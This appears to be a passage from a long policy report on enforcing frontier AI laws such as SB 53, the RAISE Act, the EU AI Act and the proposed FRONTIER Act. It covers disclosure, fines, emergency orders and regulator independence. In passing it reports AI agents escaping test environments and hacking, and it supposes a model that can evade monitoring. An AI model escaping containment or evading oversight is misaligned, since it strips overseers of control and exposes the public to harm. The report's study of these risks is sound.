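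A broad victory for the company could endanger more than training data summaries. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a ruling applying strict scrutiny could put SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 at risk. Not all free speech advocates side with the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require the disclosure of accurate, useful information about commercial products.

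### Facts are safer than opinions

The climate decision that the judges cited, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is the best guide so far to which parts of the frontier laws are vulnerable. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court ruled two to one on November 9, 2026, that California could require large companies to publish the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and found that they helped investors.

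By contrast, the court found that a law that would have made companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change was probably unconstitutional. The reports required predictions about uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judgments about how a business should respond. The court considered these subjective opinions on a politically contested subject, so it applied strict scrutiny. It reached the same conclusion about making companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers, partly because companies would often have to estimate them.

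This was a preliminary ruling, and other judges may disagree with it. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked mandatory disclosure of emissions figures as well. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) says a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court could review the dispute.

An AI developer's count of how often its models escaped a test environment last quarter resembles the emissions figures. Its published opinion on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk reports, because it predicts an uncertain event on a subject people strongly disagree about. SB 53's public reports include assessments of this kind, so they are probably more open to a free speech challenge than its incident reports.

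California would have a reasonable defense. The climate law required companies to disclose how outside events might affect them, while SB 53 requires developers to disclose how their own products might affect other people, which is closer to ordinary product safety disclosure. Developers also choose their own tests and risk thresholds under SB 53, so the state is not forcing its view of AI on them. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

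Making a factual report confidential strengthens the government's position further. In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit noted that two other appeals courts had declined to treat routine reports to agencies as compelled speech. One case concerned a tax form for large cash payments, and the other concerned reports by investment managers. A company filing such a report gives officials information but does not have to spread a message it disagrees with. The Ninth Circuit saw compelling reasons to follow the other courts' approach but did not need to adopt it, because it upheld the Oregon law under *Central Hudson*.

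A government that wants the public to have the information can also publish it itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring professional fundraisers to tell donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity, and suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers already filed.

The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend if it followed this advice. The July text would make a developer post an IVO's findings on its website, even if the developer thought they were wrong. Those findings would include a judgment about whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. If the under secretary posted the redacted report instead, readers would get the same information and the developer would not have to publish an opinion it rejected.

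### Searches and admissions

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, limits surprise inspections. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on request, and a hotel operator who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four, because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they were punished for refusing. Officers who suspected that someone would alter the register could guard it until the review.

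A law that fined an AI developer for not handing over its logs on the spot would be flawed because the developer would have no chance to object to a judge first. Legislators could fix this by giving the developer a few days to object and forbidding it to delete anything in the meantime. The judge would then apply the lenient test for subpoenas, which would usually favor the regulator.

The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, which officials can inspect without a warrant if the law sets clear limits. In *Patel*, it said it had recognized only four: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards. Frontier AI has much less history of regulation than these industries, so Congress should not assume that the exception would cover government evaluators stationed inside a developer. Congress could require developers to agree to inspections as a condition of a license, or require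 officials to get a warrant if a developer refuses them entry. Such a warrant can rest on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the company broke the law.

American companies have no right against self-incrimination, although their employees do. Companies in the EU have a limited right. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company objected to questions in a price-fixing investigation. The EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove the company's guilt, but could not make it admit to breaking the law.

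This limit should not hinder the AI Office much. It could require a developer to say when its staff first saw agents reach the internet, and to provide the messages staff sent about it. It probably could not ask the developer to confirm that its safeguards fell short of the AI Act's requirements, but officials could work that out from the dates and messages.

### Whether publication changes what companies do

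Publication carries more legal risk than confidential reporting, so it matters how much publication achieves. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly with the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures.

James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, reported that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Between 1988 and 2000, reported releases of the chemicals listed throughout that period fell by nearly half.

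It is hard to know how much of the reported decline was real, or how much of it publication caused. The government was also tightening pollution laws during those years. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. Lori Bennear (2008) studied Massachusetts, where factories had to report only if they used more than a set amount of a chemical. She estimated that up to 40% of the decline there might have come from factories that fell below the threshold and stopped reporting.

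Better evidence comes from drinking water regulation. In the late 1990s, the federal government began requiring larger water suppliers to mail customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

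Water customers could compare the figures with a legal limit, which readers of AI safety frameworks usually can't do because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. A few figures in a common format, such as each developer's loss-of-control incidents per quarter, would be more like the water reports and easier to defend in court because they are factual. But publishing the counts would give developers more reason to monitor less closely, and reported incidents might fall without a real decline, as some factories' reported emissions seem to have done. The regulator would therefore have to check some of the published counts against the developer's own logs.

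## Penalties for refusing, delaying or misleading

A regulator can check a developer's published incident counts against its logs only if the developer hands over the real logs. A developer that expects handing them over to delay a launch may prefer to pay a fine, which under the state laws would be tiny compared with the cost of the delay.

### From a late answer to a recall

Some companies answer late because they are disorganized, so a regulator will often start with a phone call and a new deadline. If that fails, it needs to be able to impose a fine that grows each day the company doesn't answer.

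A one-time fine is a poor way to make a developer answer a regulator, because the developer can pay it and still not answer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let penalties build up daily. Article 101 of the AI Act, which sets the EU's fines for frontier developers, has no daily rate. But the EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge a large online platform up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day it withholds information. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum would be about $7 million a day.

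American judges can go further. In 2023, a federal judge gave Twitter a deadline to hand prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account, with a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay that doubled each day. Twitter complied three days late and paid $350,000. After 20 days, it would on paper have owed more than $52 billion. An AI regulator with no power to impose fines could ask a court for similar escalating fines, but it would first have to persuade a judge to enforce its demand, which took years in the Transocean case.

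The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue in the EU. Withdrawing all its models there would cost it about $27 million a day in lost sales, and after 55 days the loss would exceed the largest fine the Commission could impose. But withdrawal would also hurt the developer's customers, so officials will hesitate to order it. Blocking only the developer's next release would do less damage. If a developer offers to reduce a serious risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

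If a developer needs a registration to operate, canceling it would work like withdrawal. But the July FRONTIER Act does not let the under secretary of commerce cancel a registration because the developer lied in a safety report.

### Punishing individuals

Managers who decide to hide something may have left the company by the time it pays a fine, but they can still be prosecuted. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about something important is punishable by up to five years in prison. After the Davis-Besse case, FirstEnergy paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries convicted two former members of its engineering staff of concealing facts from the nuclear regulator. Neither went to prison, but in 2017 a court sentenced a Volkswagen manager to seven years for helping to deceive US regulators about diesel emissions.

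The federal law on false statements doesn't normally cover reports to a state office, such as the incident reports developers send to California. If the FRONTIER Act passed, developers would send similar reports to a federal official, and lying in one could be a federal crime even though the bill's reporting section sets only civil penalties.

Criminal liability could fall on the wrong people. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, it fell on staff who had helped prepare the answers, and at an AI company those staff would be safety researchers. Britain's Online Safety Act handles this better. When the communications regulator, Ofcom, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offense by withholding information or lying, that manager can face up to two years in prison for not taking all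 reasonable steps to prevent the offense.

### How much each law charges

| Law or bill | Maximum fine for withholding or misleading | Power to stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Only if the developer has no current registration |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
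| FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaching an emergency order | Emergency order; also if the developer has no current registration |

California's fine depends on how serious the violation is. The law does not specify whether each day of delay counts separately. A large developer that hid 80 reportable incidents could owe up to $80 million. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report an incident.

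In Europe, giving a misleading answer is a separate offense from breaking the safety rules, with the same maximum fine. Obstructing an evaluation also carries that maximum, as Mondaq notes. This is sensible, because if lying carried a smaller fine, a developer that had broken the safety rules would do better to lie about it. EU competition law has this flaw. A company can be fined up to 10% of its revenue for running a cartel but only 1% for misleading investigators. In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about whether it could link its users' accounts to WhatsApp accounts, but Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp stood.

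The EU's percentage does little against a developer with no sales. A startup like Safe Superintelligence would face at most the €15 million alternative.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, but only after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July text on Rep. Trahan's website defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." The risk would have to be foreseeable and material, and reach the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm in a single incident. The model would also have to be involved in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

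In an urgent case, the secretary could issue a provisional order before completing that finding. Rep. Trahan's office says the order would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would last 45 days. A final order could follow with the full written finding and would last 90 days unless renewed.

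Each order would have to state its reasons, what the developer may not do, and what would end the restrictions. The developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order and the developer would not have to prove that its model was safe. The developer could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and appeal that court's decision. Willfully disobeying an order would be a crime.

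Putting the burden of proof on the government is a reasonable protection after the Fable 5 episode, when the administration forced a model off the market without publishing its criteria. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they could probably still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

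The same protection could help a developer that hides evidence, because the secretary would need proof of danger and the developer would hold most of it. The developer's silence alone would not justify an order. Legislators could let the hearing officer assume that records a developer refuses to produce would have hurt its case, as judges sometimes do when a party to a lawsuit destroys documents.

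### When hiding information pays

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine is larger than the gain from hiding the information:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation and collects the fine, F is the size of the fine, and G is the developer's gain from the violation. Honesty is more profitable than the violation when p is greater than G/F.

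Suppose a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year finds that its new model can evade monitoring. Reporting this would delay the launch and cost $500 million. For each maximum penalty, the table shows how likely detection would have to be for hiding the result to cost more, on average, than reporting it.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Not enough even at 100% |
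| One FRONTIER Act violation lasting a year | $365 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| Two FRONTIER Act violations lasting a year | $730 million | 68% |
| EU maximum | $1.5 billion | 33% |
| Breach of an emergency order for a year | $3.65 billion | 14% |

California's fine would be 0.2% of the gain, so the developer could treat it as a minor expense. The penalty under the FRONTIER Act depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If the court counted hiding the test as two violations, a false public report and a missing incident report, the penalty would double.

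Regulators rarely impose the maximum. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. That was about 0.25% of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent, while the law allows up to 10%. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the maximum under the AI Act, the invented developer would pay about $38 million, which would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

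The calculation also leaves out the delay between the gain, which comes at launch, and the fine, which may come years later. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year and pays the EU maximum after three years, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 33% to 44%.

The formula also omits factors that strengthen deterrence. Customers may leave a developer that has lied about safety, and injured people may sue it. Many employees won't lie to a regulator even when it would be profitable, and a scheme to hide a test result might need dozens of them to stay silent.

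The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a company that fears a larger fine may work harder to hide the evidence. Daily fines put pressure on a developer that openly refuses to answer, but they can also discourage a developer that has hidden an incident from confessing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that confessed after hiding an incident for 200 days would owe up to $200 million. A law could avoid this problem by sharply reducing the fine for developers that come forward before anyone asks.

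Finally, the formula compares the fine only with the developer's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. A fine large enough to remove a $500 million gain would be far too small to compensate the public for a catastrophe, and a developer ruined by the catastrophe could not pay.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down naturally, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, its supplier 3M told the company that PFOA had caused eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had been exposed during pregnancy. Two of the babies had eye or nostril defects, and tests found PFOA in umbilical cord blood. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities.

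*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents to reconstruct DuPont's decisions about PFOA. In 1984, the company found the chemical in local tap water. Executives considered burning the waste, which would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 dollars over the life of the project. They decided against it and increased production. By a deliberately low estimate, the resulting illnesses cost society $369 million.

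DuPont did not start paying large sums for this until 33 years later. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984. Spending $18.8 million to avoid it would therefore have made financial sense only if DuPont thought it had at least a 19% chance of being caught and punished. They doubt its executives thought the chance was that high.

The 19% figure depends on the discount rate, and the documents do not prove that executives made this calculation. Shapira and Zingales say they found no clear evidence that anyone consciously decided to harm people. But the case shows how a large penalty can lose most of its deterrent effect if it comes decades late.

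The disclosure law also favored the government. The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly about evidence of substantial risk, and allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, later $27,500. The agency learned of the withheld data in 2001, when Rob Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont for a local farmer, sent it documents from the lawsuit. At those rates, withholding a single finding for nearly 20 years could have cost DuPont more than $180 million.

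DuPont settled with the EPA in December 2005 for $16.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $10.25 million as a penalty and agreed to spend the other $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained through its own administrative process. The whole settlement equaled 0.06% of DuPont's sales that year, which were about $26.6 billion.

An AI regulator could have the same problem if it set large daily fines but relied on developers to report themselves. Shapira and Zingales argue that larger penalties alone may encourage companies to suppress more information. They would rather improve detection, partly by letting private citizens sue polluters on the government's behalf. Under similar federal laws on fraud against the government, the person who sues usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. At those rates, an informant would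 receive at most $300,000 for an SB 53 violation, which may not tempt an AI researcher with millions of dollars in company shares. Larger fines would be more useful if part of the money went to people who exposed violations.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have been fined under any of these laws. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. California has been able to enforce SB 53 since January, but *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state's suit over the breach relies on older laws and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

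The European Commission has pursued companies that stayed silent. Besides asking leading developers about safety, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29.

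Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information." Under some other EU laws, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a "simple" request, but not for ignoring it. Article 101 makes no such exception for frontier developers, so ignoring a simple request would be risky.

On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, as saying that both companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A fine for concealment cannot make a developer report an incident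 it never noticed, although the Commission could still punish poor monitoring.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the new questions covered the number of incidents, any effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission received answers on November 24 and had imposed no penalty when KultureGeek published *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). It plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

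Bloomberg's sources suggest that if the companies invoke the AI Act's research exemption, the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Developers also have more time to bring older models into compliance, generally until August 2, 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

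Even if the Commission opens proceedings soon, a fine could be years away. It began a formal investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028. The Commission could use interim measures sooner in an urgent case.

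## The regulator's independence, staff and budget

The European Commission can fine OpenAI or Anthropic, but the politicians who would approve the fine also have to deal with the American president. Soares reported that in July, after the Commission announced a fine for Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price." He would probably react no better to a fine for a leading AI developer.

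A regulator is independent if it can follow its evidence even when that displeases politicians or the industry. This usually takes four protections:

- The regulator's leaders serve fixed terms, and nobody can dismiss them for an unwelcome decision.
- Its funding is secure, often because the companies it oversees have to pay for it.
- It can publish its findings without a minister's or a company's permission.
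- It has no duty to help the industry grow.

These protections have drawbacks. Leaders whom nobody can dismiss may go on making bad decisions for years, and a levy on companies can make the regulator depend on them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, which could switch to a different regulator. Washington Mutual alone supplied between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue. The office's examiners found hundreds of serious problems at the bank, but the office did little about them before the bank failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office two years later. With about five frontier developers, each might pay a fifth of an AI regulator's budget, so legislators would have to set the levy in law and prevent developers from choosing their regulator.

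### Three regulators that also promoted their industries

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and make sure the plants were safe. In 1965, researchers working for it estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the estimate, and the public saw it only in 1973. By then, hearings on emergency cooling systems had revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the systems would work.

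Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the promotion of nuclear power to a separate research agency, which also took over the nuclear weapons plants.

The new regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it inherited its predecessor's safety staff, rules and habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 2002, the regulator's inspector general concluded that it had let the corroded Davis-Besse reactor keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

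The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties and regulated the safety of the rigs. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that revenue had come to dominate the service's work. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service to be split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and royalties.

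After the split, the head of safety no longer had to meet leasing targets. But all three bodies still answered to the Interior secretary, who had to balance safety against drilling and revenue. The presidential commission had recommended a safety chief with a fixed term, but Congress did not create the position. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before Deepwater Horizon.

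Before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 concluded that the industry had captured the regulator. That September, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms, with parliament's consent. Japan also restricted the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

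The authority holds its main meetings in public and can apply new safety standards to old reactors. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, citing a possible active fault beneath Tsuruga 2.

But politicians still choose the commissioners. In 2014, the government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had pressed companies hard about earthquakes. One of the new commissioners was an engineer who had received money from the industry. In 2022, the authority's staff privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with economy ministry officials before the commissioners took up the subject. The commissioners approved new rules the next year by four votes to one.

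### How the AI enforcers compare

| Body | Who chooses its head | Where its money comes from | Duty to promote industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Yes, including AI |
| California attorney general | Voters | State budget | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Governor | State budget | No |
| New York's AI office | Governor appoints the head of its parent department | Parent department charges the firms it supervises | For finance, not AI |
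| Proposed federal regulator | President | Congress | Parent department promotes American business |

The EU AI Office has the clearest conflict between its roles. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes a body that investigates developers and also helps businesses adopt AI. Only two of its six units, compliance and safety, work mainly on rules. The office is part of the Commission, so it cannot fine a company that the commissioners want to leave alone. Christoph points out that centralization does have an advantage. EU privacy law relies on 27 national authorities, some short of staff, and this has slowed enforcement.

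California's attorney general is more independent because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. A governor who disliked the lawsuit against OpenAI could not have fired Rob Bonta for bringing it. But the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the safety reports, answers to the governor. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from technology workers and investors, so a governor has some of the same reasons to go easy on the industry that the Minerals Management Service had. SB 53 limits the office's ability to withhold bad news by requiring it to publish an anonymized summary of incident reports every year from 2027.

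New York's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. The law that created the department requires it to foster the growth of the financial industry, but that duty does not extend to AI. The department already funds itself by charging banks and insurers, so it has experience with the kind of levy an AI regulator would need.

The three main federal proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which helps American companies export. The department would therefore both promote and regulate the same industry, much as Interior did with oil. Commerce would also be under the president's direct control, as it was during the Fable 5 episode.

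### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some federal regulators by letting presidents dismiss commissioners only for a good reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had this protection, but in March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that their termination letters alleged no misconduct and said only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities."

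On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Court held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The FTC issues binding regulations, judges cases and sues companies, all of which the Court counted as executive power. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed for-cause removal protection.

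Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. Trump had already fired a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

The Federal Reserve seems to be an exception, though lawyers disagree about how firm the exception is. According to the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history. National Law Review says the Court left room for the protection without definitively settling the issue. Either way, a new AI regulator would lack such a history.

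The ruling makes little difference to the federal AI bills, since presidents could already dismiss an under secretary of commerce. But it probably rules out the most obvious alternative, an AI commission whose members a president could not fire.

A safety board that only investigated and made recommendations might be no safer. The Chemical Safety Board is that kind of body, and it is on Sotomayor's list. The Court left open protection for agencies with no executive power, but the majority said that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Serving a subpoena on an AI developer might well count.

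Congress can still make a regulator harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. These rules can also slow a regulator down, which would be dangerous if it had to stop a model quickly. To avoid this delay, Congress could let a single commissioner open an investigation but require a supermajority to close it. It could also have developers send their safety reports to congressional committees and the regulator at the same time, so that a president could not keep a bad report secret by firing whoever received it.

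### About 40 people in Brussels

The EU unit that oversees frontier models has about 40 people. In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff in the whole AI Office, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. By 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. Late July counts of the unit were slightly lower, at 36 in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

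In 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff and oversaw 94 operating reactors. That is about 30 people per reactor, though some of the staff work on other things, such as nuclear waste. If the EU's safety unit divided 37 people among the five best-known developers, each would get about seven. The unit also has to watch Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

Outside estimates of how many staff the EU needs are much higher. In a report that Christoph cites, the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports a researcher's estimate of more than 150, and Voss wanted over 200 people working on the AI rules in 2025. Pour Demain and Voss both favor stricter enforcement, so their targets may be on the high side, but the gap is still large. The compliance and safety units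 have 71 people between them and expect about 40 more positions in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Filling them all would bring the total to about 111.

The EU AI Office may not fill its open posts quickly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year. In November, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans to hire another 53. By August 2026, the office had only about 145 staff. Its safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience, but he had not worked directly on AI safety. The Brussels Times' *EU's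 landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

Pay is one reason for the slow hiring. Transformer found AI Office job postings offering $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Candidates for the office must also be EU citizens, and some accept other jobs while they wait months for their applications to be processed.

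Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can do better. The institute can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. By August 2025, it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. At least two people had moved there from the AI Office that year. The institute started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. But it has no AI law to enforce, so it cannot compel a developer to cooperate.

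The regulator could afford competitive pay if developers covered the cost. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.1% of the revenue of one developer that takes in $50 billion. The EU already charges large online platforms a fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no equivalent for frontier developers. The harder problem might be political, since EU officials would have to accept some new recruits earning several times as much as their managers.

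A regulator with a small staff tends to rely on what developers say about themselves. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Pour Demain and other groups object in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Uuk also reports that Voss has criticized enforcement since August as "not on the level" he would like.

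### How developers shape the rules

Developers can also influence a regulator before it exists, by helping to write the law that sets its powers. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds the draft much weaker on the whole than the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

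Anthropic's draft would require outside assessors, but they could certify themselves and would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that assessors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for assessors or for what counts as a safe model.

The draft would also require the government to win in court before blocking a model. The judge would give no deference to the department or the assessors, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the draft, state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk either, so Calvin thought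 it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved after the Fable 5 episode, and since *Slaughter* it would be hard to give a federal regulator much protection from the president. But a developer could keep using or selling a model while the government tried to prove its case in court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would avoid that delay.

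Hashim also credits the draft with going further than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the section on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Letting assessors certify themselves also seems to conflict with chief executive Dario Amodei's call for outside evaluators inside every frontier company.

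OpenAI has supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised about $125 million in 2025. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

Developers' advice can be useful even though they have an interest in the result, because they know which records exist and which deadlines are realistic. But a company may sincerely support disclosure while opposing the powers officials would need to act on it, so legislators should look at its position on each power separately.

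### One rulebook or a federal minimum

Developers and legislators disagree most about whether a federal law should override state ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Supporters of a single national rulebook point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If each state made its own rules, the strictest large state could in effect set the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there. States would also compete with each other and with the federal government for the few people who can assess a frontier model. State officials usually lack the security clearances needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

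Their opponents prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. They worry that Congress will override state laws and then take years to update its own. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, argued that if Anthropic's draft displaced state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that could change over time.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power. In the late 1960s, Minnesota set much stricter limits on radioactive releases from a new nuclear plant than the commission did. The plant's owner sued, and in *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that only the federal government could regulate radiation from the plant. Minnesotans therefore had to rely on the commission, despite its conflicting roles. The commission proposed much tighter release guidelines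 the same year, which suggests that Minnesota's demand had not been unreasonable.

*Slaughter* makes a federal minimum more attractive, because the president can dismiss the federal regulator but not a state attorney general. If the White House protected a favored developer, California or New York could still investigate it.

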